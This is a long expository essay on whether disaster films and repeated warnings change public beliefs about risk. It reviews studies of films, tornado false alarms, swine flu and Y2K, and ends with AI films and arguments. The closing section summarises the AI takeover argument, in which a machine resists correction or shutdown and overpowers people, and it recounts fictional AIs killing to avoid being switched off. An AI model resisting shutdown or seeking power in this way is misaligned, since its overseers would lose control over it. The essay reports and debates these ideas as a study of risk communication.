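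Americans learned little from Katrina about whether hurricanes were dangerous, but a good deal about how badly their governments could handle one. Those governments had rehearsed almost the same storm a year before, in the Hurricane Pam exercise. This made the slow response stronger evidence of incompetence, because a competent government would be much less likely to respond slowly after practicing.

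## Do disaster films change what people believe about real risks?

On Sunday 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) reports that 62 per cent of the televisions in use that night were tuned to it. The film reached more than two-fifths of the country at once, whereas *The China Syndrome* had a small audience before Three Mile Island. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people before and after it.

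### *The Day After*

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) report random national telephone surveys conducted before and after *The Day After* on the evening ABC broadcast it. They estimated the audience at more than 80 million. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or of defence. The researchers also looked at communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new campaign against nuclear weapons. Unexpectedly, people rallied round President Reagan. ABC had followed the film with a discussion programme on which his secretary of state, George Shultz, defended the government's policy, which may have helped him.

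Surveying everyone in one evening gave other news little time to affect the answers, but it also gave viewers little time to think. People had been arguing about the film for weeks, so anyone the publicity had already frightened would have sounded frightened in the first survey too.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, started earlier, surveying people two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They found substantial changes. People were more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, less keen to survive one, and less confident that they could help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

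The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that most of the polls reporting little change measured opinions about government policy, while their own study measured feelings and expectations. A viewer could easily become more afraid of nuclear war and still think that American missiles were the best way to prevent it.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible. But three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, and that news could also have depressed both viewers and non-viewers.

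Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons, but the surveys don't support that claim for opinions about policy. Powell writes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that the sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film came out.

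### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and causes a new ice age within days. Scientists and politicians argued before the film opened about whether it would alert people to climate change or make the subject look silly.

For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) ran two nationally representative US surveys. The first was a week before the film opened and the second was four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. He concluded that the film considerably affected how its viewers saw the risks of global warming. Both viewers and non-viewers expressed a high level of concern, though fewer actively worried about it.

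An effect on viewers may not show up in national polls. The film sold roughly 30 million tickets in the United States, enough for about one American in ten. If it had persuaded an extra 10% of its viewers that global warming was dangerous, the national figure would have risen by one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed filmgoers at a cinema in Norwich, England, between 5 and 12 June 2004. They filled in one questionnaire after buying a ticket and an almost identical one when they came out. Of the 404 who started, 301 completed both. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26 per cent became more concerned, 12 per cent less, and 61 per cent gave the same answer.

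The viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, though the film is about neither. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food hardly changed. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people think of environmental problems as connected, so a film about one may raise concern about the others.

The answers about likelihood went the other way. On an eight-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain", viewers' average estimate that they would experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32. Lowe and colleagues summarise this as a reduced belief in extreme events, which goes a little beyond their figures. They asked about sudden climate change of the kind in the film only afterwards, when viewers gave it a middling 4.34, so there is no earlier figure to compare. After seeing the film, some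 viewers may have taken "climate change" to mean an instant ice age, and meant only that they didn't expect to live through one.

The film's realism seems to have made it harder to learn from. Most viewers could say what caused the disaster in the film, a flood of fresh water into the North Atlantic, but only 30 per cent named greenhouse gases. "You didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started," one viewer said. Another thought he would have taken the same film more seriously if the BBC had made it. Both comments are consistent with people discounting a danger when they suspect that their impression of it comes from an unreliable source.

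Forty-four per cent of viewers promised to do more for the climate than they already did, and fewer than 5 per cent saw no point in doing anything. When eleven of the viewers came to discussion groups a month later, their sense of urgency had mostly gone. One had started recycling more, and another said the feelings fade "as you get on with your day-to-day life".

The American and English studies have different weaknesses. Leiserowitz could compare viewers with non-viewers, but Americans who chose to see the film may already have been more concerned about the climate. The Norwich study compared each person's answers before and after the film, and only 5 per cent had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films. But it had no control group that answered the same questions before and after a different film, and some people may have given the answers they thought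 the researchers wanted. The changes were also small, roughly a fifth of the usual spread of answers for concern and less for likelihood.

### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young ran an early test of whether films affect opinion about AI, using the example of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears people got from the *Terminator* films.

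In a study published in 2018, Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they say they asked everyone which of a list of popular films and television series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, so that the first group would have science fiction in mind. They also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

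Neither change made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter likewise found that support for a campaign against the weapons did not depend on whether its name included the words "killer robots".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering questions about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their views, only a few mentioned science fiction.

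The researchers assigned the order of the questions at random, so they can be fairly confident that a reminder of science fiction has little effect on most people. They did not randomize how much science fiction people had watched over their lives. The fans may have learned to distrust armed machines from films, or people who worry about technology may enjoy films about it. The weak effect of a reminder also doesn't prove that the films had no effect. By 2018 nearly every American adult knew what a Terminator was, so people learned nothing new from the reminder, and the researchers had no comparison group who had never heard the story. People may also be poor judges of where their fears come from.

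### Synthetic experiences

In *Synthetic experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave (2017) offer a theory of how fiction might affect beliefs over a longer period. They argue that people absorbed in a story, including presidents as well as ordinary viewers, process it as if witnessing the events, even impossible ones. These "synthetic experiences" can change beliefs, strengthen existing ones or displace what people have learned from more reliable sources.

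The influence of films on belief would matter most for dangers that nobody has lived through. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner observes that history has few examples to compare with a catastrophe caused by a new technology. He is surprised only that people don't think of *The Terminator* more often when they discuss AI.

Daniel and Musgrave's main example is the influence of Tom Clancy's novels on American officials, from Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union to the September 11 attacks. Richard Clarke testified that he knew of the danger from aircraft partly through Clancy, which is the kind of evidence they need. But in *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a published debate about the theory, David Sylvan objected that officials may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. Kathleen Brennan thought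 the example was too easy, since everyone knew that conservatives in Washington liked his books.

Valerie Hudson accepted that stories influence officials, and had once watched senior government analysts argue passionately for half an hour about which Marvel superhero best represented the United States. But she found it hard to see how to measure that influence when everyone has absorbed so many contradictory stories. She also doubted that many stories are still so widely known that a politician can assume everyone will understand a reference to one. Daniel and Musgrave replied that experiments could at least set limits on how large the effects are.

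In experiments, stories have changed political opinions, at least for a while. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, without reducing their trust in government. Reddan, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in an online experiment with 749 people that a full-length film about prisoners increased support for criminal justice reform (*Film intervention increases empathic understanding of formerly incarcerated people*). That film is about people whom the system has harmed and points to a remedy, whereas Norwich viewers complained that *The Day After Tomorrow* offered none.

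*Let's Get Reel*, a 2026 preprint, casts doubt on the idea that video is especially persuasive. Participants received a foreign policy scenario as a short description, a long text, a long text with pictures, or an AI-generated video. Contrary to the study's hypothesis that the video would have the strongest effect on emotions and policy preferences, it did no better than the long text and slightly worse than the text with pictures. All three were more effective than the short description. If this is also true of professional films, which cost more and last longer, a detailed newspaper series such as "Washing Away" could be as persuasive as a film to anyone who read it through.

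Another experiment suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised, AI-generated scenarios that made distant policy risks feel closer to readers. Compared with an ordinary description, the scenarios shifted attitudes to science funding by a small amount, 0.16 standard deviations, and attitudes to protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.54. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their opinion of it much better. The researchers think attitudes may be easier to change when they are less settled, though the experiment compared only two subjects.

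This could help explain why *The Day After* changed so few opinions about defence policy. Americans had been arguing about nuclear weapons for nearly forty years. A film about a danger that few people had considered might change more opinions if people watched it.

### What the studies don't measure

Like the laboratory experiments on imagining, almost all of this research ends before a real disaster occurs, so it can't show whether a film amplifies or dulls people's reaction to one. Hardly any studies have recorded, before a disaster, which films people had seen and then measured their opinions afterward. The survey of horror fans in April 2020 came fairly close, but it asked about their viewing only after the pandemic had started.

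A film that barely changes viewers' answers to a questionnaire could still have a large effect on how they respond to a real disaster. For example, someone might be no more worried about nuclear power after seeing a film about a reactor accident, but still recognise a real accident sooner.

The follow-ups are also short. The Norwich discussion groups met after a month and included only people willing to come back. Their fading concern suggests that a film seen years before a disaster would make little difference. But *It's the End of the World and They Know It* cites a 2007 study by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter titled "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time". Such an increase could occur because people remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a story. A film's effect on belief may therefore outlast the concern it causes.

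To learn whether disaster films change beliefs about real risks, researchers would have to ask several thousand people what they watch and what they believe, then keep in touch with them until a disaster occurred. *Feeling moved by a film may prompt people to reflect and engage* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on German television evenings built around political dramas, in which emotionally moving films seemed to encourage viewers to think and become politically active. Researchers could use broadcasts like these to conduct the first interviews, but they would need funding for the years of waiting.

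### *Jaws* in Western Australia

A film can also affect policy through a small number of politicians. Christopher Neff, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, has studied how governments respond to shark bites. He calls politicians' use of the plot of *Jaws* "the Jaws effect". In the 1975 film, one "rogue" shark repeatedly hunts swimmers near the same town.

In an interview for Salon's *How "Jaws" ruined everything for great white sharks* (2014), Neff traced the pattern through three episodes in Western Australia. In 2000 a shark killed Ken Crew near Cottesloe Beach in Perth, in front of many people. The government took three hours to authorise a hunt, and nobody found the shark. In 2003 a shark swam close to a kayaker at the same beach and hurt no one. Colin Barnett, the opposition leader, whose constituency included Cottesloe, said it was the same shark and wanted a policy of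 killing it before it could attack. By 2011 Barnett was premier. After three deaths within three months, his fisheries minister also blamed a single shark and ordered it killed. The "imminent threat" policy of 2012 let officials kill sharks near popular beaches before they bit anyone.

Neff says there is no evidence that a great white shark has ever behaved like the one in the film. He admits that nobody can prove the deaths involved different sharks, but sharks commonly travel 50 to 70 kilometres a day and seldom go round in circles. The 2011 hunt may even have temporarily increased the danger, because the baited hooks attracted more great whites towards the coast.

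Neff gives three reasons why the story appeals to politicians. It provides an explanation within hours, whereas scientists need time to investigate. It lets them blame the shark when the government might otherwise be blamed. And it suggests a solution that will usually seem to work, because fatal bites are so rare that years may pass before the next one. Neff's *Hollywood Responses to Animal Politics* describes a similar hunt for a "rogue" shark in the Seychelles, also in 2011.

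His evidence for the film's own influence is less direct. When Salon asked whether politicians had explicitly cited *Jaws*, he answered that they were drawing on a familiar story and described their claims about a single returning shark. Victor Coppleson, a Sydney doctor, had developed this theory of the rogue shark after the First World War and published a book on it in 1958, before the film came out. Barnett also had to satisfy voters at Cottesloe. The film probably made the theory much better known and easier to use, but Western Australia might have hunted sharks anyway.

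The film's story did not always persuade people. In 2014, more than 300 scientists signed a statement against the state's programme of baited lines, and large crowds protested on the beaches. That September, the environmental regulator advised against extending the programme, and the government dropped the extension. Scientific American's *The Applause for Jaws despite Flaws* (2025) gives the film some credit for growing public appreciation of sharks.

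### President Reagan's film screenings

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film and other events that autumn led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. In the same diary entry, quoted by Mental Floss, Reagan concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". He already believed in deterrence. The film may have made him more anxious to avoid a war, but so could the other alarms of 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise worried Moscow.

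The path from film to policy is clearer for *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber conflict. Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

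The review that followed led to a directive on computer security, which President Reagan signed in September 1984. It gave the National Security Agency, the government's eavesdropping service, a leading role in protecting federal computers. Many members of Congress disliked giving a spy agency so much power over civilian systems, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that took much of that power away.

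Experts had understood the problem long before Reagan asked about it. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that computers sharing a network would be vulnerable, and the screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him. The film brought his sixteen-year-old warning to Reagan, who could order a review. Real hackers also helped keep public attention on the subject. In the summer of 1983 the FBI identified a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee showed a clip from *WarGames* at its hearing on computer security that September.

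Reagan's question was only about the teenager's break-in. In the film, the break-in becomes dangerous because the military has handed control of its missiles to a computer that can't tell a game from a real war. The 1984 directive was also about protecting information and keeping intruders out.

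## Do repeated warnings make people stop listening?

Willis Ware's warning about computer networks took sixteen years to reach a president. People who warn of rare disasters often wait that long and have to repeat themselves. The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, occurs when people respond less to real warnings after earlier ones proved false. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and record which ones came true.

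### Counting false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an event that then doesn't happen. A tornado warning also counts as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or period. The US National Weather Service calculates the false-alarm ratio by dividing false alarms by total warnings. If forecasters issue 100 tornado warnings and tornadoes follow 25 of them, the ratio is 75 per cent, which is close to the actual US figure.

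Good forecasters can still have a high ratio of false alarms. Nesse (2018) explains in *The smoke detector principle* that frequent false alarms are worth tolerating when responding takes few resources and missing a real danger could be catastrophic. Suppose it costs $1,000 to salt a town's roads, and $5,000 if they freeze without salt. Salting pays whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20 per cent. On nights with a 25 per cent chance, a sensible manager will salt every time and waste the money on about three nights out of four.

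Even if each warning takes up little time, the total can be large. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004.

### Do tornado false alarms cost lives?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They concluded that issuing warnings more readily would not by itself save lives, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit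 of warning of more tornadoes.

Casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned people in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning to ask what they had done. In 804 interviews, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By the study's estimate, the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower when the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

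The people interviewed didn't seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings in most of the areas were false. Their own ratings didn't predict whether they took shelter. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected what people did. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

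A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where on average 87 or 88 per cent of warnings in their counties had been false. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice when nothing happens. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. But almost a third of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens when warnings are usually right.

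### Salting the roads

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms without changing anything else about where people live. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, volunteers played the manager of a road-salting company, with the costs of $1,000 and $5,000 described above. According to LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the analysis covered 354 psychology students, who each made 60 decisions using overnight forecasts. Most also received a computer's advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salting. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

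| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students followed the advice less when it produced the most false alarms, but they also followed it less when it produced the fewest, probably because it then missed most of the freezes. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference, and telling people the probability of a freeze worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 (1.00 means that people made the same decisions as those who had no advice) and led to better decisions.

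LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Even that may overstate the role of distrust. A manager has little reason to consult a computer that advises salting the roads on 56 nights out of 60, because the advice gives almost no help in telling one night from another.

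*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a similar test, run online with members of the British public. People who had experienced many false alarms spent less on protection when a warning came. The effect was small compared with that of the forecast probability, which they still took into account.

### Cost, explanation and trust

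The field studies give little support to the idea that false alarms do the most harm when responding takes the most time and money. The strongest evidence of a cry-wolf effect concerns tornadoes, even though sheltering from one usually takes less than an hour. Evacuating for a hurricane can take days and cost a family a great deal, but LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would do so again.

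A better explanation may be that people can usually see why a hurricane warning proved unnecessary. They follow the storm on television and watch it hit somewhere else. According to Trainor and colleagues, when a tornado doesn't appear, nobody tells the public that the warning was false, or why. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond just as well to the next warning, though repeated false alarms are harder to excuse than a single one.

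People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Most counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, overflowed or broke a levee. Trainor and colleagues interviewed Americans, and 41 per cent described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35 per cent described it as a warning without good cause. Some of that 35 per cent spoke of lies.

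Trust may affect which description people choose. In 2026 the authorities in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered hundreds of people to leave the coast before a storm. One buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but the damage was limited, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) argue that people who already distrust institutions treat such episodes as evidence of incompetence or overreach. They recommend that officials publish a review after each emergency, though it would be most useful to people who are still willing to believe it.

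### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 flu spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Laboratories found a swine virus that seemed related to the 1918 pandemic virus. Scientists thought another pandemic was possible, but the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

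About 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, got the vaccine. The government suspended the campaign in December after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The director of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, lost his job.

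There is little evidence that this weakened the response to the next warning. When another flu virus spread from Asia and the Soviet Union in 1977, the American government did not try to vaccinate everyone. But that virus was fairly mild and mostly infected young people, so a smaller response made sense anyway. Parents had evidently not given up on vaccines in general. A drive to vaccinate children began only four months after the swine flu campaign stopped and reached its target of about 90 per cent within three years, helped by state laws that required vaccination for school.

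The next campaign to vaccinate the whole country against a new flu virus came in 2009. News reports mentioned Guillain–Barré syndrome, and many Americans told pollsters they doubted the new vaccine's safety. About a quarter of the population still got the vaccine, a slightly larger share than in 1976. This is only weak evidence against a lasting cry-wolf effect, because people in 2009 could see that the virus was already spreading.

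### The pandemic of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009. In July the British government published a worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths, but the review by Dame Deirdre Hine later counted 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

The German doctor and politician Wolfgang Wodarg accused drug companies of influencing the WHO to exaggerate the danger. His motion in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, was titled "Faked pandemics". In June 2010 the Assembly adopted a report by the British MP Paul Flynn that criticised wasted public money and unjustified fear. The *British Medical Journal* reported the same month that makers of flu drugs had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO guidance. Shortly before it declared a pandemic, the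 WHO had also removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the official study of the 1976 campaign, found no evidence that commercial interests had driven the WHO's decisions, though it criticised the organisation's secrecy. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the pandemic, but a 2012 study estimated that the virus had killed around 280,000 people worldwide in its first year. Because many of the dead were young, the pandemic was worse than a simple comparison with ordinary flu suggests, but it was still far milder than governments had feared.

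France offers the best evidence of a later effect. In national surveys, the share of adults who viewed vaccination unfavourably rose from about one in ten in 2005 to nearly four in ten in 2010. Among people invited for a free flu vaccination each year, uptake fell from about 60 per cent in the pandemic winter to about 52 per cent in the next. The public had other reasons to be suspicious, including disputes about the vaccine's ingredients, so the exaggerated forecast may not explain the whole fall.

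Officials may react to a false alarm more strongly than the public does. France had about a billion surgical masks in its state reserve after 2009, when opponents mocked the health minister for overspending, but only 117 million when COVID-19 arrived. The WHO waited until August 2014 to declare the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international emergency, and some critics suspected that the accusations of 2010 had made it timid. Mackie (2016), in *‘Deaf Ears’*, describes how agencies that warn of floods and bushfires may also play down a danger or delay a warning because they fear people will tire of hearing it. Belief in the cry-wolf effect can thus suppress warnings even where the effect is weak.

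### The year 2000 and the prevention paradox

Many programmers in the twentieth century saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. Experts warned that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900, and that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on the day.

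Nothing was supposed to happen if the repairs worked, but many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. A warning that leads to successful action looks false afterwards, a problem now often called the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase in 1981 for a different problem, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who takes part.

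The millennium bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared far less than others and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued from such cases that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that organisations could have fixed many faults as they appeared. Defenders of the repairs reply that less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already corrected. Both arguments have some merit, so the lack of serious failures at New Year is poor evidence either that the threat was a hoax or that the repairs prevented a disaster.

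The paradox also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because they can always claim that their warning prevented the disaster. The claim is credible only if somebody took a specific action that could have prevented the disaster. It is plausible for the Y2K computer bug but not for swine flu in 1976, because the virus had disappeared before vaccinations began in October.

### Warnings with and without a date

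The year-2000 warning had a deadline, so everyone could see when it had passed. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen on time, the forecast was wrong, but the danger may still be real. In 1985, American government scientists expected a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, before 1993, but it didn't come until September 2004.

Other warnings have no date. Experts say that a pandemic or a great earthquake will come sooner or later, and some say that an AI system may one day escape human control. One quiet year can't prove them wrong. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without it, so a quiet decade is hardly any evidence against the warning. If somebody puts the chance at 20 per cent a year, there is only an 11 per cent chance of a quiet decade, so one should make listeners doubt the figure. A warning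 with neither a date nor a probability can't be proved wrong by a missed date or a quiet decade, but people may get tired of it.

There is much less evidence about this kind of fatigue than about false alarms. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* reports that Israelis had grown used to the threat of rockets and missiles and increasingly saw it as less of a personal risk. They still expected a war to be terrible, but most did not expect one soon. Habituation may be one reason. Another may be the Iron Dome missile defence system, which had made the threat less dangerous, so some of the drop in concern may have been sensible. The study also notes that civilians died or were injured in the conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014 because they did not follow emergency instructions.

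A warning that gives no date can stay useful if it changes when the danger does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* argues that people lose faith fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. It suggests that volcano alerts should instead describe a raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. A high fire-danger rating isn't wrong just because no fire breaks out that day. These ratings work because foresters can measure heat, wind and dry vegetation, and can lower the rating after rain.

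## What stories and warnings about AI were circulating before the summer of 2026?

Most people saw a film about an AI system escaping human control before they heard an expert warn that it may happen. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were also giving this warning, and some people suspected it was marketing.

### Four films and an argument

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft, kills most of the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors. The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have defeated humanity and farm human bodies for electricity while keeping the minds busy in a simulated world. In *Ex Machina* (2015), a humanoid robot named Ava persuades a young programmer to help her escape from her maker, then leaves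 him locked inside her maker's house.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind the real concern:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running and to gather resources, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise.
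3. A machine that can improve its own design might quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When its makers see that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch it off, it will probably resist.
5. If it is much more intelligent than they are, they will probably lose.

Critics reject the conclusion. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called it "very unlikely and speculative".

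HAL and Skynet both attack when people try to switch them off, so those films match the argument fairly well. *2001* also has a version of the Midas problem. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it has been ordered to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. Ava's manipulation of the programmer resembles what researchers fear from a machine more persuasive than people. The power station in *The Matrix* matches nothing in the argument. Most of the films also leave out the huge gap in ability between the machines and people, since the heroes need a chance of winning.

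Many experts worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI turning on its makers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power second with 23.5 per cent. "Dangerous capabilities" was also in the top five, but AI takeover was not. Takeover probably ranked lower because of the five-year limit, since many experts expect it later, if at all.

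### Who knows the stories

*The Terminator* sold about 11 million tickets in America, *Terminator 2* 49 million in 1991, *The Matrix* 34 million and *Ex Machina* 3 million. These estimates come from dividing box-office takings by average ticket prices, and they leave out television, video and streaming. Even *Terminator 2* sold only enough tickets for about one American in five, so the story must have reached many people in other ways.

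Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how people use such stories by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom were studying science or technology. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They separately asked what the student expected to happen.

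Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without being prompted, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had also mentioned it. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario, as in "Like the Matrix!" One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People had much more trouble describing good futures, which usually amounted to present-day life with more convenience, such as robots that cook and wash up.

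Students who could imagine an AI disaster did not necessarily expect one. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, although the interviewers may have encouraged this by asking about the next 50 to 100 years. A few had come to view AI more favourably because they found the films so negative. Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots, but some thought the new systems made the films look more realistic.

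Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction plots. The students' answers make this kind of discounting plausible, but none of the students was reacting to a real incident, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

### The argument over *The Terminator*

Some people who worry about AI have long regarded films like *The Terminator* as a nuisance. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face gave a "dumbed down" picture that invited mockery. He argued that the danger came from machines indifferent to people, not malevolent ones like Skynet. In a 2018 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI takeover, said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator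 on every article. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject.

A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, collected these last two remarks and replied that they get the plot wrong. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Skynet is protecting itself, much as the argument about AI predicts. In skluug's view, advocates who deny the resemblance and then describe machines exterminating humanity will seem confused or evasive.

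Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and based his account on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano replied that Matthews had misunderstood one of them, and that it "really is more like Terminator".

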